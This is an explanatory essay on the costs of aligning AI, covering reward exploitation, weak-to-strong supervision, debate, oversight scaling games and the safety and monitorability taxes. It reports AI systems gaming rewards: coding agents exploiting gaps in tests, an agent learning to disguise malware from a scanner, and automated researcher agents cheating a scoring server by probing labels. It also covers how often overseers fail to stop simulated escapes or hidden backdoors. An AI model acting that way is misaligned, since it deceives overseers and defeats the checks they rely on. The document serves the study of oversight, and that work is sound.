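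Developers can also compromise by letting the agent learn from real rewards over the next $M$ steps and relying on approval after that. A larger $M$ usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more room to cheat. Longer steps usually have the same effects, so each step must be short enough that the agent can't do anything unacceptable within it. Stronger agents may therefore need shorter steps, and overseers may have more of them to judge.

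### What exploited rewards cost a rival

Rewarding results can make a system look better than it is. Suppose a coding agent trained on results passes the tests on 90 out of 100 jobs, but 20 of those programs don't work because the agent exploited a gap in the tests. An agent trained on approved steps passes on 80 jobs, and three of those programs don't work for the same reason. The first agent has the higher test score, but the second produces more working programs, 77 to 70. The first agent's customers also have to find out which 20 programs are bad.

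The developer of the first agent can fix the tests and retrain it. If the retrained agent passes on 85 jobs and only five of those programs don't work, it is ahead again, with 80 working programs to the second agent's 77. So exploited rewards put direct training at a lasting disadvantage only if developers can't find the exploits or finding them takes too much work.

A program can check answers to mathematics problems almost perfectly when the correct answers are known, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that rewarding results works very well for these problems. Rewarding results is much less reliable for the large, hard-to-check tasks on which Redwood Research found models cheating, so training directly on results has less of an advantage there.

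Monitoring helps for now, but training an agent on the monitor's warnings may teach it to evade the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes money by sending out malicious software. If training penalises the agent whenever a scanner detects the code, it could learn to compress the code to avoid detection.

To find out which agent is better, a developer has to use tests that neither agent trained on. In the coding experiment, anyone who looked only at the training scores would have chosen the wrong agent.

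## Whether a weak supervisor can bring out all a strong model can do

A large model trained on prediction learns a great deal that nobody ever labelled. Direct training can use all of this knowledge, but training under human oversight may bring out only the part that people can check, because an overseer can't reward a model for knowing something the overseer can't confirm.

### Knowledge that nobody can check

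In 2020, Christiano described information as accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check also answers correctly about it. He called the rest "inaccessible information". For example, a model trained to predict what Alice will say next may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking. Developers can compare its predictions with what she says, but they can't check the picture directly.

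*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. A network trained on a few hundred days of observations could accurately predict the planets' positions many days ahead. Astronomers could confirm every prediction without learning anything about gravity.

This can create a performance gap that more labels won't close. Suppose 100 of a power company's 1,000 turbines have hidden cracks, and its inspectors can find only 60 of them. A strong model could detect all 100 from the turbines' vibrations. If the company trains the model on the inspectors' verdicts, a model that reports every crack is marked wrong 40 times, while one that reports only the cracks an inspector would find gets a perfect score. With a million labels instead of 1,000, the model that reports every crack is marked wrong 40,000 times.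 A rival that trains a model to schedule repairs, and rewards it for preventing breakdowns, can benefit from its ability to detect all 100 cracks, even if no one is told about them.

The inspectors could catch up by waiting to see which turbines break. But Christiano was also thinking of facts with no such record, like whether a computer that looks normal has been hacked, or what a company's inventions are really worth. He compared relying on checkable facts to running a company based only on what is easy to measure. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure, including customers' goodwill and code quality, and would lose to competitors that took these into account.

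Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report its knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". Two very different models can pass the same checks. One translates its knowledge into words, and the other predicts which answer will please the person training it. Christiano feared that the second might be easier to learn, since a model that predicts people well already has most of what it needs, while the first has to learn to describe its knowledge in terms people understand. Training a question-answerer alongside the main model, as he had proposed, doesn't by itself determine which kind developers get.

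Ordinary training on human ratings can already go wrong like this. In 2024, researchers led by Jiaxin Wen found that it can raise people's approval of a model's answers without making the answers more correct.

Christiano doubted that amplification or debate alone could solve the problem, because he expected models to eventually know things that no amplified overseer would ever produce. But he didn't show that this obstacle can't be overcome. How much knowledge a weak supervisor can bring out of a strong model is partly an empirical question.

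### Small models supervising large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by having small models supervise large ones in place of humans. They hoped the supervisor wouldn't have to teach the large model anything new. A model that can write complicated code, for instance, should already have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked.

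They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three scores:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{large model with weak labels}-\text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct answers}-\text{small model}}.$$

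Suppose the small model gets 60 per cent of questions right. The large model gets 75 per cent after learning from the small model, and 90 per cent after learning from correct answers. The PGR is 15/30, or 50 per cent. On 1,000 questions, a rival's model trained on correct answers would get 150 more right. If the small model had scored 86 per cent, the same PGR would leave the developer only 20 questions behind, so the shortfall depends on the size of the original gap as well as the PGR.

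The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, as well as on chess puzzles and the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model.

| Task | PGR from simply training on weak labels | What helped |
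|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but above 40% for some small gaps | Going through two models of intermediate size, especially for large students |
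| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers added about 10 to 20 points |

The confidence method adds a term to training that strengthens the large model's own predictions, even when they contradict the small model's labels. If the small model labels a claim true but the large model assigns a high probability to it being false, the large model can keep its prediction. The method worked very well on most language tasks, but it made some results worse, especially when the two models were close in ability.

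The poor result on ChatGPT's comparisons is the most worrying for training under human oversight, because developers use reward models to train other models. Burns and colleagues didn't know why this result was so much worse than those on the language tasks. They concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Burns and colleagues' experiments also support the turbine example. When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen all the labels once, because it was learning the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited labels, they would expect the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It finds that the main limits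 come from the weak model's quality and the training objective, and that the strong model shouldn't train for too long on weak labels.

Stopping training at the right moment would help, but finding that moment requires correct answers. On the language tasks, using those answers to decide when to stop raised the PGR by 15 points over training to the end. A developer wouldn't have them for work that nobody can check.

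Still, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Training on weak labels also seemed to make correct knowledge easier to find inside the model. On some of the language tasks, a simple classifier reading the large model's internal signals was right 72 per cent of the time. After this training, a new classifier was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a model fully trained on correct answers. But the classifiers were trained on correct answers, so the result shows that the model had the knowledge but doesn't give an overseer without those answers a way to get it out.

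Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising a superhuman model may be harder than supervising GPT-4 with a smaller model. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, so it could easily learn to copy its human supervisors, whereas GPT-4 had no particular practice at imitating smaller models. GPT-4 had also probably read questions like the ones in the tests, along with human answers, but nobody will have written superhuman answers for a future model to read. But Burns and colleagues found that a weak image classifier could supervise a stronger vision model that had seen no labels in pretraining, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on having seen the answers.

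They also measured only how accurately the reward models judged answers, without using them to train another model. As DeepSeek found with its process reward models, a reward model that ranks answers well can still fail when the model being trained learns to exploit it.

### Labels from the model itself

If a weak supervisor's mistakes hold a strong model back, developers could try leaving the supervisor out. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label its own training examples, searched for a set of labels that made sense together, and then trained the model on those labels.

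Suppose the examples are "Paris is the capital of France", "Lyon is the capital of France", "Rome is the capital of Italy" and "Milan is the capital of Italy". With the labels true, false, true and false, the model can easily predict any one label from the other three, because they all fit the same idea of truth. With true, false, false and true, it can't. The method scores a whole set of labels $D$ by

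$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all the other labels})-I(D),$$

where $y_i$ is the label for example $x_i$, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets how much predictability matters. If the model gives each label in the first set a 90 per cent chance, the sum is about −0.4. If it gives each label in the second set a 30 per cent chance, the sum is about −4.8, so the first set scores higher.

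Labelling everything true would also make the labels very predictable, so the method needs a rule that two different answers to a question can't both be right. It usually starts with about eight random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time and fixes contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that improve the score and occasionally accepts one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck.

Training a model on its own labels worked as well as training it on correct labels for recognising common misconceptions and checking school mathematics. It worked better than training on labels from paid raters for choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers. The most relevant test for superhuman AI was guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. People got 60 per cent right, while the model trained on its own labels got 80 per cent, the same as one trained on correct labels. So here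 the model already had an ability that human labels would not have brought out.

The method can't identify a human preference that the model couldn't predict from its training. Wen and colleagues showed this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. When they asked the model only which poem was better, its labels were no more accurate than random guessing.

They also tried a version of the method on a much larger system. They trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of answers labelled by the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, then trained an assistant against it for 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant against a reward model based on Anthropic's human labels. A reward model from Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, perhaps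 because the human labels were better for the last two.

This is strong evidence that a developer can replace a lot of human labelling. It is less informative about whether a model trained this way can compete with one trained directly, because both assistants learned from a reward model's judgement of their answers, and neither was compared with the best system Anthropic could have built. The assistant trained without human labels was also weaker in mathematics and code, where direct training has the clearest advantage.

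It's also unclear how much oversight remains when the model supplies its own labels. Wen and colleagues suggest using the method within Constitutional AI, where people would check that the model interprets their principles as intended. If people can't understand the work the model is judging, they would have trouble checking this too, so the original problem of weak supervision returns.

The labels could also fit together because they follow some pattern other than the truth. For example, if some answers in a training set are written confidently and others hesitantly, a method might sort them by confidence instead of correctness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several methods that prompt a model or read its internal signals, including some that learn from easy questions and then answer hard ones. All did worse when the data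 contained a very noticeable pattern unrelated to truth. They were also often overconfident about questions of value, and some had trouble when the data had many more of one label than the other. Combining several predictors helped with some misleading patterns but didn't fix the problem.

Those results suggest that earlier tests were too optimistic because they used unusually clean data. They also make Christiano's problem more concrete, since "what an expert would say" is almost as consistent a pattern as the truth. On a real task without known correct answers, the method could find the wrong pattern without anyone noticing.

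### AI agents that look for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to supervise a strong model with a weaker one. The copies had a shared forum, tools for training models, and a server that returned the PGR of each method they tried. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion.

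Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which chat answers people prefer. Their best PGR was 23 per cent. The agents reached 97 per cent in five days, using 800 hours of ag time and about $18,000 of computing and model use. This kind of task, reward modelling, had given the weakest results in the 2023 experiments, so the improvement was large, although the models and data were different.

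Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the supervisor was most confident about, then more gently on all of them, and reached 68 per cent. Another estimated how reliable each of the supervisor's labels was, combined that estimate with the student's own prediction, and reached 78 per cent.

Suppose the supervisor says answer A is better, and it is right 70 per cent of the time on comparisons like this one. Before training, the student gives A only a 20 per cent chance of being better. The combined estimate is

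$$\frac{0.7\times0.2}{0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.8}\approx 0.37,$$

so the student trains on a label that favours B. If the student had started at 50 per cent, the estimate would have been 70 per cent for A, and the supervisor's label would have stood. The method can only correct mistakes when the student already has a useful opinion.

The agents also found ways to cheat. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels. In a coding test, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, without using the supervisor. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries but had not predicted these tricks. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so they may also have adapted their methods to the test in less obvious ways.

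Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, when tested on new subjects, the agents' best method had a PGR of 94 per cent in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding. Their second-best method reached 75 per cent in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Even 47 per cent was about twice the best result from the methods people had tuned, so at least some of what the agents found worked beyond the data they had developed it on.

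The gains didn't hold at production scale. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's usual training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account describes it as the one combining the supervisor's label with the student's opinion, and that method's PGR was well below the best. The pretrained model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels, as in the example where the student starts at 50 per cent.

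Wen and colleagues tried only one way of asking the model for its opinion, so the method might work with a better one. They didn't test the agents' best method at this scale. The 97 per cent figure comes from two small models, so a developer can't assume that a leading model would recover nearly as much. The cheap search may be more useful than any method it found, since a company could afford to repeat it on larger models if it had a reliable way to score the results.

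### Helping the judge

Developers can also strengthen the weak supervisor. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people discussed questions with an unreliable chatbot before answering. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than people without its help. Apparently they could use some of the model's knowledge without accepting all of its claims.

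Debate gave larger measured gains in a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and others. Judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of language-model judges from 48 to 76 per cent and that of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent. This closed 54 per cent of the gap to a perfect score for the models and 70 per cent for the people.

The debaters' advantage in that experiment was that they could see the story. They could help the judge by quoting it, which is much easier than explaining an idea the judge can't follow. Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind also found in 2024 that debate helped weaker models judge stronger ones when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, coding and logic questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

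Training a model to help the judge hasn't reliably solved this either. One of the four methods in the 2026 human baseline trained the strong model to write criticisms that would help the weak model judge answers. None of the four scored above 23 per cent on the chat test, where 100 per cent means matching the strong model trained on correct labels. DeepSeekMath-V2's critics did help in mathematics, but they learned from experts' scores.

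### How far ahead a system can get

A method that works when the overseer is slightly weaker than the model it oversees could fail when the overseer is much weaker. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as this gap grows in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from deceiving it or escaping, and rated each model separately in each role.

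They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. If the overseer's rating in a game is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time.

General capability helps more in some games than in others, so Engels and colleagues plotted each model's rating in each game against its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected a model to need some minimum ability to play at all, then to improve steadily until it played perfectly. They used the trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the system's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's.

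| Game | The overseer's job | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers have to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | The overseers | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing two models argue | The overseer | 51.7%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | The system | 10.0% |
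| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | The overseer | 9.4% |

A judge that ignored the debate would do almost as well, so the debate figure is much less encouraging than it looks. More encouragingly, more capable judges chose the right answer more often, and more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. The same was true in two of the three other sets of questions the researchers tried, so a developer might benefit from training a model specifically to judge.

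The estimates already account for overseeing the system in stages, which the researchers call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. The 2023 experiments used a similar method, bootstrapping, which improved the chess results but gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

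Whether stages help depends on how much the game favours the overseer. Suppose a 100-point increase in general ability adds 100 points to both sides' ratings in the game, and the system is 400 points ahead. If the game favours neither side, oversight succeeds 9 per cent of the time in one stage and 6 per cent in two stages of 200 points each. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, oversight succeeds 50 per cent of the time in one stage and 58 per cent in two. With four stages, the success rate falls to 52 per cent because there are more chances to fail.

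These are rough estimates. The researchers told models to deceive the overseer, and acting out an escape in a game is very different from attempting a real one. They also assumed that the trends they measured would continue for stronger systems. In the code game, even the strongest models they tested didn't do much better than 50 per cent against the weakest overseers. Stronger models were better only at writing faulty programs that still passed the ordinary tests, not at hiding the faults. The games also used models from 2025 or earlier, and the faults were often obvious to people.

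A limit on oversight could become a limit on performance. By the same formula, an overseer needs a rating in the game about 510 points higher than its opponent's to succeed 95 per cent of the time in one stage. If the game gives the overseer a 700-point advantage over an equally capable system, and general ability helps both sides equally, it can oversee a system about 190 points more capable than itself at that success rate. Engels and colleagues didn't find such a large advantage in their games at a 400-point gap in capability. A developer who insisted on 95 per cent would have to strengthen the overseer before training a more capable system, while a rival who didn't could train one without waiting.

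## How much ability alignment training costs today's models

Companies put their assistants through alignment training before selling them, so researchers can measure how that training changes a model's scores. The measured change depends heavily on the baseline they choose, because no leading laboratory appears to have published a version of its assistant trained only for ability.

### Small models lost more than large ones

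Anthropic first measured alignment's effect on ability by using a prompt instead of training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave language models a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of writing Python code, small models did much worse with the prompt than without it, apparently because the prompt confused them, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better.

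On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered the scores of both small and large models. The layout of the questions affected scores much more, so this loss may not mean much.

A long prompt also makes a model more expensive to run, since the model has to process it every time. Askell and colleagues therefore trained models to make the same predictions without the prompt that the originals made with it. If $p_0$ is the original model and $C$ is the prompt, training minimises

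$$D_{KL}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

which is zero when the two sets of predictions match. This removed the running cost, but people who compared the two versions preferred the prompted one about 53 per cent of the time.

A prompt is a very light form of alignment, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods might reduce performance more. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested a stronger method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models of many sizes on people's judgements of which answers were more helpful and which were more harmful, then compared them with the pretrained models on seven tests of language and knowledge. Small models got much worse. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models got better when the prompt contained only the question, and did about as well as before when it also contained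 worked examples.

The improvement disappeared once the pretrained model was given a few examples, which suggests that the training mostly made existing ability easier to use. Bai and colleagues also trained models already specialised in code, and the models' programming scores went up.

They expected large models to lose less ability because further training erases less of what larger networks have learned. They also warned that experiments on small models alone could mislead researchers about how much ability large ones lose.

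A pretrained model is an easy baseline to beat. A more realistic comparison is with models trained to be helpful but not harmless, which Bai and colleagues also trained. The two aims conflicted, since a reward model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance at judging the other. Even so, the models trained for both stayed very helpful and were much less harmful, and larger reward models handled the combination better.

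### InstructGPT and its repair

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors preferred the answers of its smallest version to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

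But the training lowered scores on some public tests, again compared with GPT-3. These tests involved answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most sensible ending to a description (HellaSwag), and translating French into English.

To repair the damage, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the model to predict ordinary text during reinforcement learning. Leaving out the penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, the combined aim is to maximise

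$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(z)].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $z$ is text from the pretraining data, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to predicting that text. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, and one change to the network would raise the average reward by 0.50 but lower the second term by 0.20. Another would raise the reward by 0.45 and lower the second term by only 0.02. Training on reward alone would favour the first change, but the second raises the combined objective more, by 0.43 compared with 0.30.

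The repair greatly reduced the losses, and the contractors liked the answers just as much. According to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike considered the losses mostly but not entirely fixed. His rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so the percentage could fall as models grow, which Christiano's strictest standard requires. But Leike thinks larger models get more alignment work in practice, because their higher development cost justifies a larger effort.

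OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into an aligned model. By the time Leike wrote about this, it could do the same in three months because it could reuse data and code. A rival that trained its model only for usability would also need much of that time.

### Reasoning models after safety training

Reasoning models showed much larger losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. The examples in one set, DirectRefusal, all give the same short reasoning before the refusal, while those in the other, SafeChain, reason at length first. The loss is measured against the reasoning model just before safety training, shown in the second row.

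| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but also erased all the model's gains from reasoning training. It may have taught the model to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. Training on SafeChain lowered scores by 7 points on average. The fall from 40 to 30 per cent on the AIME amounts to three problems, since the test has only 30.

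The safety training took only 10 minutes on eight chips with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, so almost the only downside for a developer would have been the model's lost ability.

Huang and colleagues say there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between safety and ability, but their other results suggest that the size of the loss varies. Training on SafeChain, a set of safety examples, lowered a DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by only 1 point, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. The researchers suspect the loss was small because another DeepSeek model had written the examples, so they resembled what this model would write anyway. When LIMO32B was trained on SafeChain, its score fell by 8 points and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

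Huang and colleagues also used a very simple method. They trained only on refusals, whereas OpenAI had mixed other material into InstructGPT's training. Their results show how much damage careless safety training can do, but a company trying to preserve its model's ability would probably lose less of it.

### Trying to avoid the loss

One explanation for the tax is that networks tend to overwrite old skills when they learn new ones. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats it this way and restricts safety training to changes that shouldn't affect general ability. If $g$ is the change that safety training would make to the network's weights, and $h$ is the direction in which general ability changes fastest, the simplest version of this idea uses

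$$g'=g-\frac{g\cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h$$

instead of $g$. Suppose safety training would change two weights by 3 and 4, and only the first affects general ability. The method drops the first change and keeps the second. This works for small steps, but small errors could add up over many of them. It also protects only the abilities that the developer measures when calculating $h$.

Other researchers change the training data. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) selects which human preferences to train on. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adapts the safety examples to the model's own way of answering, which is consistent with the DeepSeek result. It also describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning while training the rest of the network for safety. *SAVeR²*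 (2026) first trains on examples of reasoning about safety, then uses reinforcement learning on moderately difficult questions with rewards that a program can check.

These methods are hard to compare because the papers measure the tax differently. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses the pretrained model as its baseline, while *SAVeR²* uses the reasoning model before safety training. The work on preference data averages many tests, which can hide a loss. If a model gains 6 points at following instructions and loses 6 at mathematics, its average tax is zero, but a customer who needs mathematics would still notice the loss.

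*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the methods available by then reduced the tax but left a slight loss of ability. It defines the tax as an inevitable effect of safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, argues against assuming that the tax is inevitable, because the studies measure different aspects of the trade-off.

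The later survey also discusses the "shallow alignment" hypothesis, which holds that some training changes a model's refusal behavior more easily than its knowledge. If so, some of the lost ability may still be in the network, and better training could recover it. But the evidence comes from selected models and doesn't show that their reasoning is unaffected.

Developers can also make a model better aligned before post-training by adding synthetic text to its pretraining data. This needs no new algorithm, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general ability.

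### Letting AI agents look for the fix

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to fix ten known problems, including deception, flattery and making things up. The agents worked on small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method was limited to about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

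The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. To protect general ability, Chen and colleagues compared each trained model with the original on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval on any of these tests was entirely below the original's.

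This check catches large losses but can miss moderate ones. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the original model gets 60 per cent right. Each interval extends about 4 points either way, so a trained model could lose 8 points and still pass. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the methods "largely" preserve ability and may harm abilities nobody measured.

People, too, found it difficult to fix a problem while keeping the model's ability. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. For three of those seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero for safety. The agents found methods that did both on all seven, although they could keep revising their work and the researchers couldn't.

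The search was also cheap. Running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, not counting the chips for training. A researcher paid $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for one eight-hour day.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment test, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to reject data that made the model refuse harmless requests more often, which would have been another loss of performance. Both scores measure alignment, so they don't show which version performed better on other tasks.

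### Paying for reasoning that people can read

A developer may also want to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, and reasoning that is easier to check can take more compute to produce. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls this extra compute the monitorability tax. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and let each reason for different lengths of time.

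A small model that reasoned for a long time could do about as well as a large one that reasoned briefly. The small model's reasoning was also easier to monitor, probably because a large model can do more of its reasoning internally without writing it down. However, the small model needed more computation per question.

Suppose the large model solves 70 out of 100 problems for $1, and the small one needs $3 to solve the same number. A developer who uses the small model pays $2 extra, a tax of 200 per cent in Leike's unit. With $3, the large model could have reasoned for longer and might have solved 73 problems. At equal spending, the developer would then solve three fewer problems in exchange for reasoning that is easier to check.

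OpenAI describes this loss of ability as small, but it trained each model only once and tested the models on mathematics, science and coding tasks similar to those they were trained on. It also didn't count how long customers wait for an answer. If Leike is right that even a 10 per cent tax may be prohibitive for a chatbot in a competitive market, 200 per cent would be far too high. A tax that large might be acceptable for an agent that could do serious damage.

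Asking a model follow-up questions about its answer takes less compute to learn more, because a developer can question only the answers that look suspicious. If the developer questions one answer in 100, and each follow-up takes as much compute as the original answer, the alignment tax is 1 per cent.

Training doesn't yet seem to add much to the ability lost to human oversight. In two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, the models' reasoning stayed about as easy to monitor, although much larger runs might change that. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent link between a model's capability and how easy it was to monitor. One small model (1.5 billion parameters) became very easy to monitor after training on instruction-following, but it also performed substantially worse.

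### When alignment makes a better product

*Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes a range from no tax, where alignment requires no sacrifice, to a maximum tax, where an aligned system would be useless. The tax could also be negative, as suggested by the title of a 2024 essay, "The case for a negative alignment tax". People sometimes use "alignment windfall" for work that helps with alignment and also makes a company money within about a year.

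The commercial argument is that customers pay for a model that does what they ask and doesn't make things up. On tasks where it should have used only the text provided, InstructGPT invented information in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. Answering questions about a given text, the skill that SQuAD and DROP measure, accounted for only 2.6 per cent of the requests in one of OpenAI's training sets. So for most customers, a slightly lower score on those tests would matter much less than having an assistant that followed their instructions.

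Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to release a large model without alignment training. Lightman and colleagues found a different kind of gain in ability when they rewarded correct steps in mathematics.

But a competitor can get the same benefit by training its model to be helpful and honest, while skipping any safety work that customers don't notice or don't like. Leike points out that the preference for InstructGPT doesn't account for content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests. So customers' preference for the helpful part of alignment training doesn't show that the rest has no downside.

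The commercial argument also depends on customers being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose two models each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. For the other ten, one responds "I don't know" and the other gives convincing but made-up answers. Customers who can check the answers will prefer the honest model, but those who can't will think the second model got all 100 right and may pay more for it. Training on human ratings can also reward the made-up answers.

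Leike expects today's alignment methods to stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Developers would then need AI to help judge the work, and he wrote that the tools to do this well were still in development. The losses measured so far come from methods that work as long as people, or tests that people designed, can recognise a good answer. They don't show how much ability models would lose if they were trained with amplification or debate on work that people can't judge.

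Automated researchers might not solve this problem either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that these researchers' work on hard-to-judge tasks could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model. Chen and colleagues avoided this risk by choosing problems with existing tests, and they accept that their results may not apply to problems without them.

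They also expect progress to slow on harder problems. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Feedback on a model's ability would still be easier to get, so ability could improve faster than alignment. A developer who waited for alignment to catch up would fall behind, even if alignment training didn't lower the model's scores.
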